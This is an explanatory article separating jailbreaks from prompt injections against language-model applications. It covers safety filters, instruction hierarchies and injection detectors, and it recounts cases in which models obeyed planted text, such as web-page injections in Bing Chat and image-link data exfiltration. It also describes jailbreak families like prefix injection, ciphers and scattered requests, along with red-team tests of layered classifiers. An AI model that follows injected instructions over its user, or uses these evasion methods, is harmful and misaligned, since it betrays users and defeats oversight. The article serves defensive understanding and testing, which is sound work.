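# Attacks on language-model applications that must bypass safety filters, and attacks that need not

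## What does an attacker have to get past in a language-model application?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text in response to text. An LLM application is software that builds prompts for such a model and uses its output, often with access to data and tools. Examples include customer-support bots, coding agents and email assistants. Two well-known kinds of attack on these applications are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety filter exists to prevent, such as explaining how to make napalm. The safety filter here means the training and classifiers used to judge whether content is harmful. A prompt injection is attacker text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user, and it may ask for something that no safety filter would block. For example, an attacker could steal an email by instructing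 an assistant to forward it, which is an ordinary task for the assistant.

### One request through an email assistant

*Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts by the software developer Simon Willison, repeatedly uses the example of a hypothetical personal assistant that reads its user's email and acts on it. The assistant may also have access to the user's calendar and be able to send messages. The user might ask it to find the latest email with a travel itinerary and forward the flight number to a partner.

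The application puts a system prompt, which the developer writes in advance, in front of that request. It describes the assistant's job and lists the available tools, with the syntax for calling each one. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) built test assistants this way in *Not what you've signed up for*. In the opening prompt, they described tools for searching the web, reading and sending email, looking up the address book and storing notes, and told the model to check whether a request needed any of them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, uses "system message" only for text from OpenAI and "developer message" for text from the application's developer, but many writers call either one the system prompt.

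The model can only generate text, so it searches the mailbox by generating a tool call, a short message in a fixed format that names the search tool and supplies the search terms. The surrounding program recognises the format, runs the search with the user's login, and appends the result to the conversation as a new message. Then it runs the model again on the longer conversation. The input now includes the itinerary, and the model generates a call to the sending tool with the partner's address and the flight number. The program sends the email. This loop continues until the model generates a message that ends its turn, which the user sees as the reply. OpenAI notes that some of these calls, such as sending an email, are difficult or impossible to reverse.

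Many applications also search a store of documents for passages related to the request and paste them into the prompt before the model runs. For the email assistant, these retrieved documents might be recent threads and the day's calendar entries.

The system prompt, user message, retrieved documents and tool results all reach the model in the same context window. This is the text a model can process in one run, up to a fixed limit counted in tokens (words or pieces of words, each represented by an integer). OpenAI's format gives every message a role, such as developer, user or tool, and the application, not the model, sets each role. But as Willison pointed out in May 2023, the input ends up as a single sequence of integers, and any difference between instructions and other text is represented only within that sequence. The role labels are tokens too, and how much more weight a model gives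 to a sentence from the user than to the same sentence from a tool depends on its training.

In *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injections, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user message and d is the set of data segments, such as documents, tool results and web pages. The model should follow the instructions in s and u and treat d only as content. An email assistant is hard to defend because, although the developer writes s and the user writes u, anyone who knows the user's address can put text into d by sending an email.

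### Four barriers

An attacker may meet up to four kinds of barrier in such an application, and each one checks something different.

The safety filter checks whether content is harmful. Part of it is safety training, which makes the model refuse requests that its developer judges harmful. The rest consists of content classifiers, separate models that block harmful requests or harmful answers. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Willison (2026) discusses in connection with a jailbreak of the company's Claude Mythos model, are an example. According to TDWI (2026), a training organisation for data professionals, developers can update safety training for new jailbreak patterns only after the patterns appear. TDWI adds that attackers reword their requests to get past input checks, so developers have to keep updating them. Output checks work better on unfamiliar inputs, but they add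 some delay and block some harmless answers. The safety filter would not stop the message in the travel example, because a flight number and an email address count as harmless content whoever receives them.

One defense is to train the model to rank instructions by their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared LLM applications to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, which gives unrestricted access to the machine. It proposed training models to follow the more privileged source when instructions conflict. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this the first training-based response to injection. The 2024 paper used three levels of privilege and trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic conflicts, while the 2026 paper defines five levels.

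OpenAI's 2025 specification has six levels of authority. Root rules come first, and no message can override them. System, developer and user instructions come next, followed by guidelines, which the context can override implicitly. Tool results and quoted text come last, under the heading "No Authority", and the model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-level instruction delegates authority to them. For example, a user who tells an email assistant to "do what Ana asks in her last message" gives Ana's email authority it would otherwise lack, so the developer cannot simply train the model never to act on an email. OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version contains an updated chain of command for resolving conflicts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*,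 found the new version similar overall to the previous one in philosophy and practice.

OpenAI's 2025 specification separates the dangers addressed by safety training and source ranking, which are easy to confuse because both are training of the same model and are described in the same document. It puts a user who wants help with a violent act under "harmful instructions". It puts a website with hidden malicious instructions under "misaligned goals", along with an assistant that misunderstands a request to tidy the desktop and deletes the files.

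An injection detector is a classifier that looks for instructions hidden in data, whether or not they ask for anything harmful. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish detectors that read only the text from detectors that inspect the main model's internal activations or attention while it processes the text. In office mail, a detector has to distinguish "Please send me the latest sales figures" written to a colleague, which is normal, from the same request aimed at the colleague's software. A list of forbidden phrases is also inadequate, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 possible texts of 50 tokens. If the detector is itself a language model, the attacker's text can also give it instructions. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, reproduced an example by Marco Buono in which the suspect text included a request that the detector report no injection,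 and the detector reported none.

The remaining barrier is ordinary code, which works the same way whatever the model generates. Permissions determine which accounts and functions a tool call can reach, so an assistant with read-only access to a mailbox cannot send anything from it. A confirmation prompt shows the user the recipient and the text and waits for a click. Link filtering limits which addresses the application will load or make clickable, because just displaying an answer can leak data. In 2023 Willison described a demonstration by Johann Rehberger in which text inside an uploaded picture led GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to output an image link whose web address contained a summary of the private conversation. When the chat window loaded the image, Rehberger's server received the summary.

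Later that year Willison advised developers to assume that an injection will succeed and to limit the damage, for example by making links clickable only if they lead to trusted domains. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which Willison welcomed in November 2025, turns that assumption into a design rule. An agent working without human supervision should have no more than two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An assistant that reads incoming mail and sends messages has all three. These controls do little to stop a model from writing a napalm recipe in the chat window, because the text itself is harmful and the model needs no permission to write it.

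### How the attacks got their names

The term "prompt injection" is slightly older than ChatGPT. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted a prompt that asked GPT-3, then a leading OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the translation request and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain instructions meant to trick the model.

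Willison proposed the name the next day, by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. If a program carelessly joins whatever a user types to its own database query, a user can type code and get it executed. Programmers fixed this by sending the query and the user's data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) recounts that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has gone further and called the comparison dangerous for defenders who expect such a fix. The centre prefers the term "confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with legitimate access that is tricked into using that access for someone who lacks it.

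Goodside may not have been the first to find the weakness. McHugh's security company, Preamble, found it earlier in 2022 and called it "command injection". In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) thinks Preamble was probably first but did not publicise it at the time. On 15 September 2022 a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and members of the public soon used the weakness to make the bot repeat its initial instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

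The term "jailbreaking" spread after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Greshake and colleagues report that users got round its filtering by inventing scenarios in which the bot had no restrictions, or by having it simulate a "developer mode". The term's meaning has never fully settled, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection.

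In all these early cases the attacker was the user, who typed the attacking text into the application. This is a direct injection. Greshake and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which a third party plants the text in material that the application reads, such as an email or a web page. The user may then be the victim. In the notation above, the attacker adds a text x to u or to one of the segments in d. The payload is the part of x that states what the attacker wants done.

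Their trials covered the test assistants as well as Microsoft's Bing Chat and the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. For Bing Chat, they hid instructions in the source code of a web page and opened the page in a browser whose sidebar let the chatbot read it. The planted text steered the model, usually for the rest of the conversation. Injections against Copilot worked in small examples but lost much of their effect inside larger programs. These were demonstrations, and those on the test assistants used prepared material, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed. Planted instructions have since turned up on the open web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, roughly one in 100,000, and a Google measurement of a 32% rise in malicious ones between November 2025 and February 2026.

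### What people mean by "filter"

People use the word "filter" for almost every barrier described above. One of Preamble's early test prompts told the model to ignore both its previous instructions and its content filters. Willison's definition of jailbreaking refers to safety filters built into the models, while TDWI's input and output filters are checks outside the model. A chart from the 2025 paper *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Willison reproduces, puts injection detectors under "filtering model". Link filtering is plain code that doesn't judge content. A report that an attack "bypassed the filter" could therefore describe several different events, with different remedies.

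Bing Chat in 2023 had at least two safeguards that could loosely be called filters. Greshake and colleagues found that the product ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak prompt, but let it continue when the model read such a prompt on a web page, and the model then complied. Even then, an answer that plainly broke the rules disappeared from the screen halfway through, because a check on outputs does not depend on where the instruction came from.

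The confusion can also lead a buyer to pay for the wrong protection. Willison warned in 2024 that a vendor may sell a "prompt injection" detector trained on jailbreaks. Such a detector could block a prompt that uses a sentimental story to get a napalm recipe from a model, but miss an email that tells the assistant to forward the latest sales figures to a stranger.

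## How can one tell whether an attack needs a jailbreak?

An attack needs no jailbreak if the model would do what the attacker wants when the person the application serves asked for it in plain words, without a cover story. The attacker then only has to get the model to mistake the request for one from someone with authority. If the model would refuse that person, or a content classifier would block the answer, the attacker also has to defeat the safety filter.

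The test is to keep the action the same and change who asks for it. For the email that tells an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to a stranger, a user would type the same request with the same address. The user doesn't need to say that the address belongs to a thief, because the model isn't given that information during the attack either. The model, system prompt and tools should also stay the same, since another model might refuse.

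An attack that needs no jailbreak can still be difficult, because source ranking, injection detectors or permissions may stop it. Damianakis and Psounis collected attack texts from twenty public datasets, including the LLMail-Inject and SaTML capture-the-flag competitions. Only about 2% of the distinct competition entries achieved their objective. But competitors submit many failed variants before one works, so a determined attacker's chance of eventually succeeding may be much higher.

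### Four requests to the email assistant

An attack needs a jailbreak if the assistant would refuse the same request from its own user. Suppose a stranger's email tells the assistant to forward the sales figures. The user could have asked for that, so the stranger needs no jailbreak. Now suppose the email tells the assistant to write a napalm recipe and send it to everyone in the address book. The assistant would refuse this request from its user, so the stranger must get it to follow the email's instructions and also bypass the safety filter. The promptware kill chain, a seven-stage model of attacks on LLM applications, has a separate stage for jailbreaking.

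In the other two cases the attacker is the user. One user asks for the napalm recipe through a story about a grandmother. The assistant already takes instructions from this person, so the attack only has to bypass the safety filter. Another user, an employee about to join a competitor, asks the assistant to send the customer list to a personal address. The assistant would do this for anyone with that login, so the employee needs neither an injection nor a jailbreak. To prevent this, the company would have to rely on permissions or a block on outside mail.

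| | The model would do it if the user asked openly | The model would refuse the user |
|---|---|---|
| **The attacker is the user** | Sending the customer list to a personal address: the attacker simply asks | Getting the napalm recipe with a story: the attacker must defeat the safety filter |
| **The attacker is a third party** | Forwarding the sales figures: the attacker must pass for someone with authority | Mailing the napalm recipe to all contacts: the attacker must do both |

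A better safety filter helps only in the right-hand column. Training the model to distrust instructions in emails helps only in the bottom row.

The wording of an attack does not reliably show whether it needs a jailbreak. Damianakis and Psounis note that assumed personas, text that discourages refusals and strings of apparent nonsense all came from jailbreak research and now also appear in prompt injections. An email could use any of them and still ask only for the sales figures. Willison pointed out in 2024 that automatically optimised strings developed for jailbreaking can also defeat defences against injection, especially those that use AI to detect it. When an attacker uses such a string to get past an injection detector, the safety filter may have nothing to block.

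### Competing classifications

Most published classifications don't sort attacks by whether the model would refuse the request. In March 2024, Willison separated jailbreaks from injections by their target. A jailbreak attacks the model, while an injection attacks an application by joining untrusted text to the developer's trusted prompt. If the two aren't joined, Willison doesn't call the attack an injection.

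Willison's main reason was that the stakes differ. A jailbreak usually led to an embarrassing screenshot, and Willison knew of no real case in which one had enabled a crime. The damage from an injection depends on what the application can do. Making a translation app talk like a pirate does no real harm, but an injection might make a personal assistant send its user's password-reset emails to an attacker. Willison also wanted to keep injection out of arguments about censorship, because some people who disliked models that refuse to explain how to "kill" a server process were dismissing injection as unimportant too.

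Some schemes for reporting flaws in AI models rank jailbreaks similarly. 0DIN's *Security boundary* rates a "guardrail jailbreak" as low severity and describes it as an attack on the model alone that needs no tools or outside data.

Sorting attacks by target helps a developer see which ones depend on the application's access. It is less helpful for the napalm email, which attacks both the application and the model. Willison acknowledged a lot of overlap between the two categories. Many chat products keep some safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them. ChatGPT, for example, kept its restrictions on DALL-E 3 images there.

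OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats injection more broadly and includes jailbreaking as one form of it. OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its top ten list of risks on 3 August 2026. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents, the new edition defines injection as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. That definition covers jailbreaks because a developer who relies on a model's refusals does not intend users to get round them. The new edition classes jailbreaking as the subset of direct injection in which the attacker aims to make the model violate its safety protocols.

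This usefully puts everything that manipulates a model through its input under one heading. But it leaves no name for the jailbreak inside the napalm email, because the email is an indirect injection. Under the 2026 wording, the prompt that Greshake and colleagues used on Bing Chat would count as a jailbreak if the user typed it, but not if the model read it on a web page.

The OWASP list also mixes causes with consequences. Its entry for excessive agency covers damaging actions regardless of what made the model misbehave, and another entry covers the disclosure of sensitive information. The theft of the sales figures could go under either of these or under prompt injection. This overlap may affect incident counts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that injection would miss the top ten if the ranking used only recorded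 incidents, although practitioners ranked it first. OWASP says fewer injections reach public databases because security teams work hard to stop them. Another possible reason is that some incident reports record the consequence and leave out the injection.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by an American non-profit, groups techniques by the attacker's purpose. It has separate entries for jailbreaking and injection, so an analyst can record both for the same attack. The *LLM Jailbreak* entry covers changing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as well as writing prompts. Someone who downloads an open model and retrains it to stop refusing has jailbroken it without injecting anything, which is a good reason not to class every jailbreak as injection.

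However, the purposes in the two MITRE entries overlap. The jailbreak entry includes getting an agent to use its tools for the attacker, which may not require getting past any refusal. MITRE's *Direct*, which covers injections by the user, mentions generating harmful content, the usual aim of a jailbreak. *Indirect* mentions gaining a foothold in the system and targeting an unwitting user. A user action or system event triggers MITRE's third form of injection. One cannot tell from any of these labels alone whether the model would have refused the request from its user.

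The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses another scheme, which McHugh describes as a framework of life-cycle stages and of attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. It helps an analyst describe the attacker, but one model may refuse an attacker whom another model would not, even if the attacker's goal and knowledge are the same. Damianakis and Psounis found that NIST, MITRE and OWASP share little beyond the split between direct and indirect injection, which corresponds to the rows of the grid but not the columns.

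Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by how it works. Some attacks fit both definitions, and others fit only one. A user who makes a translation tool write computer code overrides the application's instructions without bypassing the model's safety training. The grandmother story is still a jailbreak when sent to a model with no system prompt, although there are then no instructions to override.

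Schulhoff used to think of jailbreaking as a subset of injection, but changed position after an online discussion that included Willison, Goodside and Greshake. One of Schulhoff's examples of injection falls in the overlap between the two. A visitor to a book-recommendation site enters an instruction to drop the task and threaten the president. The instruction overrides the developer's prompt. If the model would also refuse to write the threat for the site's owner, the visitor needs a jailbreak as well.

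PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy, sorts injections only by how the attacker constructs the text. It leaves out what the text asks for, because an attacker can use the same construction with almost any request. This helps testers vary their attacks systematically, but two emails with the same disguise get the same label even if one asks for sales figures and the other for instructions for making napalm.

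McHugh's classification is closest to the test. It separates "alignment bypass", which an attacker needs when the model would otherwise refuse the payload, from "capability abuse", which makes an agent use permissions it already has. An attack can involve either, both or neither. McHugh classes a prompt that uses the "Do Anything Now" persona to get harmful text as mainly alignment bypass. EchoLeak, which took data from Microsoft 365 Copilot using access Copilot already had, is mainly capability abuse.

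An investigator can use these labels to decide whether to examine the model's refusals or the agent's access. However, McHugh's "alignment bypass" label also covers defeating constraints in the system prompt, so it is broader than "jailbreak". An investigator could not tell from the label alone whether an attacker had overcome safety training or a system-prompt rule, such as a shop's rule against discussing competitors.

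In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) classify 507 attack types, drawn from 932 research papers and their own threat modelling. They call an attack a safety bypass if it succeeds through harmful output, and system hijacking if it requires the model to act. They also record which layer of defence each attack gets past. About 74% of the types target safety and alignment, but this share reflects what researchers have studied rather than how often attacks happen.

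This division draws attention to agents' actions, but models can refuse to take actions as well as to produce text. For example, an assistant might refuse to email threats to its user's contacts. None of the 49 types of indirect injection in the taxonomy falls under safety bypass, so none matches the napalm email. Three sets of tests that Iyer and colleagues examined have the same gap. HarmBench tests only safety bypasses, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test only indirect injections that hijack tools or steal information.

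### Hard cases

A refusal can come from the developer's instructions rather than the safety filter. Suppose the system prompt forbids the assistant to send mail outside the company, and the assistant refuses when a user openly asks it to send the sales figures to an outside address. To check whether an attacker would need a jailbreak, the developer can delete the rule from a test copy and repeat the request. If the model now complies, the attacker has to get around the developer's instruction but not the safety filter. The developer could make the attack harder by enforcing the rule in code that blocks outside addresses.

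Under the same check, the DALL-E 3 restrictions would count as application instructions if the image generator complied once they were removed, even though some of them existed to prevent harm. An attacker would then need an injection to get around them. If the generator still refused, its own safety filter would be a second barrier.

Sources classify attempts to extract the system prompt differently. MITRE includes discovering system information among the purposes of a jailbreak, while Damianakis and Psounis class extracting a confidential system prompt as an injection that breaks only the application's rules. OWASP's 2025 list had a separate entry for system prompt leakage. Respan reports that OWASP renamed the entry "Hidden Context Exposure" in the 2026 edition and widened it to include tool descriptions and retrieved policy documents.

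The text of a system prompt is usually harmless, and the developer who wrote it is entitled to see it. If the model refuses only because the prompt tells it to keep the text private, the attacker needs no jailbreak. If the prompt contains no such instruction, the model may print the text for anyone who asks. OWASP advises developers never to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control.

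Models also refuse inconsistently, because text generation is partly random. Damianakis and Psounis therefore define an attack's success as a probability. The test's result is likewise a rate, the share q of open requests that the model fulfils. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A model that refuses 90% of the time would have about an 88% chance of complying at least once in 20 attempts, so a user who can keep asking may not need a jailbreak.

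For a planted instruction, a tester can make the same request many times in the user's message and many times in an email, then compare how often the model complies. If it complies with 95% of the user's requests but only 10% of those in emails, the main barrier is the source of the request. If it complies with 5% in both places, the safety filter is probably the main barrier, though source ranking could also be reducing the second figure. The comparison can mislead if a classifier checks only what the user types, as Bing Chat's appeared to in 2023, judging by how it handled jailbreak prompts. Refusals of the user's requests would then overstate the barrier to an attack by email.

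A tester checking a dual-use request, which has both legitimate and harmful uses, should first make it without giving a reason. For example, a security team might ask the assistant to draft a fake bank notice to see which employees click on it, and a criminal might want the same notice for fraud. If the model complies without a reason, the criminal does not need a cover story. If it complies only when told about the staff exercise, a criminal who invents the exercise is bypassing the safety filter by lying. MITRE's entry lists asking for disallowed content as part of a story or an educational scenario among common jailbreak strategies. The model cannot reliably tell the criminal from the honest team, because both might type exactly the same words.

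McHugh describes an authorised security test of a system that used several agents to manage customer accounts. The testers presented their request as an approved database diagnostic, and an agent passed database attack code to its customer-lookup tool. McHugh labels the claim of approval as "capability abuse", since the agent already had access to the tool. But the claim may also have kept the agent from refusing. To find out, the testers would have to send the request again without the claim.

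## How do attacks on the safety filter itself work, and how hard are they now?

A user who wants a napalm recipe mainly has to defeat the safety filter, and how hard that is varies widely between models and topics. Expert testers got past one leading model's filter in ten minutes with a method that was already public. Against the best-defended models, experts have needed many hours or days, and have sometimes got only part of what they wanted.

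### Why safety training fails

Developers train a model to be helpful and also to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can use the first aim to defeat the second. *Jailbroken* (2023), whose explanation many later papers use, calls this problem "competing objectives". One example is prefix injection, in which the user tells the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The phrase is harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes it. In ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such an opening, so the most likely continuation is an answer. Another example is refusal suppression, in which the user sets wording rules that forbid the usual phrases of a refusal.

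The paper's other explanation is "mismatched generalization". A model learns language from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it may be able to follow a request in a form that its safety training never covered. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) gives the example of Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to combinations of attack methods. A model that resists two methods separately may still fail when one prompt uses both, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training.

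These explanations suggest different fixes. Training on more languages and encodings should reduce the mismatch, but it would do less about competing objectives, because a model that refused every unusual instruction about wording would be less useful. How much each cause contributes is unclear. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two-part explanation a prominent hypothesis and says researchers still don't have a good understanding of why particular attacks work.

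More capable models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute thinks the main factor is how much effort a developer puts into defences.

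Safety training also fails sometimes when nobody attacks it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same Anthropic model, but Fable has extra classifiers for subjects such as biology and hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two reports that Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to about 97% of harmful requests in seven languages. The other 3% or so needed no jailbreak, by the test in the previous section.

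### Families of jailbreak

Role-play and false context, as in the grandmother story and the invented staff exercise, make a request look harmless. Encodings, ciphers and uncommon languages change the request's form but keep its meaning. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies, so the model continues the pattern. Automated search tries thousands of variations and may produce a string that looks like nonsense to a person. Decomposition splits the request across several messages or documents that each look harmless.

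Newer models resist some of these attacks better. Anthropic's reviewers tested Mythos 5 with a simulated user who asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, each as a separate technical question. The model refused the later requests because of what its earlier answers already amounted to when taken together.

### What layers of safeguards change

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer as the model writes it. The developers generate training examples for both from a written "constitution" of harmful and permitted content. The output classifier stops many attacks that work by confusing the model, including many-shot jailbreaking, because it judges the answer however it was produced. The input classifier can catch prompts that try to get round the output classifier, for example by asking for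 the answer in code.

An attacker now needs a prompt that passes the input classifier, a model that complies, and an answer that passes the output classifier. The answer must also be accurate and detailed enough to use.

When an attack gets past only one layer, people may disagree about whether it counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the method only coaxed the model into continuing despite its refusals, and left the separate classifiers working. That reply is fair for bioweapons, which the classifiers cover. But the method did defeat the model's safety training, which is enough for an attacker on any subject that no classifier covers.

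Multiplying the pass rates of a system's layers gives a simple but possibly misleading estimate of its overall strength. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 varied attempts, with these invented rates. The input classifier lets through 10%, the model complies with 20% of those, the output classifier misses 10% of the harmful answers, and half of the remaining answers are usable. Multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.001, or one usable answer in the 1,000 attempts.

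This works only if passing one check doesn't change the chance of passing the next. Suppose instead that most of the 100 prompts that pass the input classifier are in a cipher neither classifier can read. The model again complies with 20, but the output classifier now misses 16 of the answers instead of 2. If half of those are usable, the attacker gets 8. The cipher might also make the model worse at chemistry, so that only a quarter are usable and the attacker gets 4.

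The correct calculation takes each rate only among the attempts that passed every earlier check:

P(success) = P(I) × P(M | I) × P(O | I, M) × P(U | I, M, O)

Here I means that the prompt passes the input classifier, M that the model complies, O that the answer passes the output classifier, and U that the answer is usable. The bar means "given". Repeated attempts aren't independent either, because an attacker who finds that the cipher works will use it again.

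*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes real attacks on Anthropic's earlier pair of classifiers that exploited a similar shared weakness. Attackers scattered a harmful request through a larger harmless text, such as a codebase, and had the model reassemble it. They also told the model to disguise its answer, for example by replacing chemical names with innocent words. The input classifier missed the scattered request, and the output classifier missed the disguised answer because it was not given the prompt.

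The disguises made the model's answers worse. One attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between the two attacks' scores because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that harm the answers less.

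Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. An answer about innocent ingredients looks suspicious next to an instruction to rename chemicals. The latest system also has a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations. The model already computes these as it writes, so the probe adds almost no computation. It screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier. The final score for those is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

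The probe helps partly because it makes different mistakes from a text classifier. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair.

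### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently gets past a model's safeguards on most of the target questions in a subject, such as chemical weapons. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a category of minor jailbreaks, which work only on requests that the classifiers block as a precaution and that are very unlikely to do harm.

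A jailbreak's breadth matters because serious misuse usually takes many steps. Someone breaking into a company's network may need help finding a flaw, exploiting it, moving between machines and avoiding detection. If each jailbreak works only for a narrow range of requests, that person may have to find a new one at each step.

### Tests of the classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks. The testers had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of criteria, and an answer counted as a success if it met at least half as many criteria as an unprotected model's answer. They classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five questions.

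| Safeguards | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Latest system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because the counts are small. If the latest system were no better than the two-stage one, testers making 198,000 attempts would still find at most one high-risk vulnerability about half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would do so about 12% of the time. The protected model and some of the questions and payments also changed between rounds.

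The hours testers spent are more informative. Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four attacks that got the oldest system to answer every question. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Testers found no such attack on the latest system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

However, experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The paper also applies a stricter standard for universality in its headline result than in its definition. An attack that gets answers to six of eight questions covers most of them, so the single high-risk vulnerability in the latest system could arguably count as universal.

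The latest system has stronger classifiers, yet it flagged only 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system.

### How long experts need

The AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the time of its 2025 report, but the effort required varied greatly. In a test of two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse, an expert needed only 10 minutes to jailbreak the older model because a publicly known method worked. The newer model took more than seven hours and required a new method. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

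This comparison covers only two models in one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute found much less progress elsewhere. Some recent models still failed against basic, widely available jailbreaks, and even well-defended models were often much easier to jailbreak outside biology. This may be because a developer built its extra classifiers for biology alone. In subjects with many legitimate uses, it is also harder to block harmful requests without refusing honest users.

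Models whose weights anyone can download are the hardest to protect. A user can retrain such a model not to refuse and can switch off any separate classifier, and the developer can't fix copies it no longer controls.

### Fable 5 and its successors

Anthropic used the same combination of probe and classifier to detect hacking requests in Fable 5, released in June 2026. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so an attacker may get an answer, but not from the more capable model they were targeting.

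Anthropic said before the launch that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, not to be unbreakable. The tests in the system card gave quite different impressions of their strength:

- A public competition received about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work. It produced no universal jailbreak and two narrow ones, both on simpler tasks. A smaller private competition produced none in 2,000 submissions.
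- The AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single questions about hacking within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably a complete one.
- An automated attacker, built from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safety training, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks. It managed 73% with the standard Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8.

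The competition probably made the safeguards look stronger than they would be against a well-equipped attacker. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The public competition also used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself. The institute used both manual and automated methods, and its automated attacker could go back and try again for up to 400 turns.

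Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, found one strategy for using Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The firm had developed the strategy on an earlier version and needed five days to adapt it. The firm spent about five more days on a published automated technique but didn't find a universal jailbreak.

The protection also obstructs honest users. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". After a reported bypass led to a US export order in June, the company trained a classifier that blocked that method in over 99% of cases but also interrupted more routine coding. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August the company cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work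 in fields such as virology.

Fable 5.1 followed in September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. In four sessions the testers produced a working exploit, but only with help from a second, weaker model. They split the work into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows, so they mostly avoided the safety filter instead of defeating it.

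Safety training can also weaken without the classifiers weakening. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, yet Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5 against the automated attacker. The November versions of Fable and Mythos still differ only in their safeguards, mainly for biology and hacking (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

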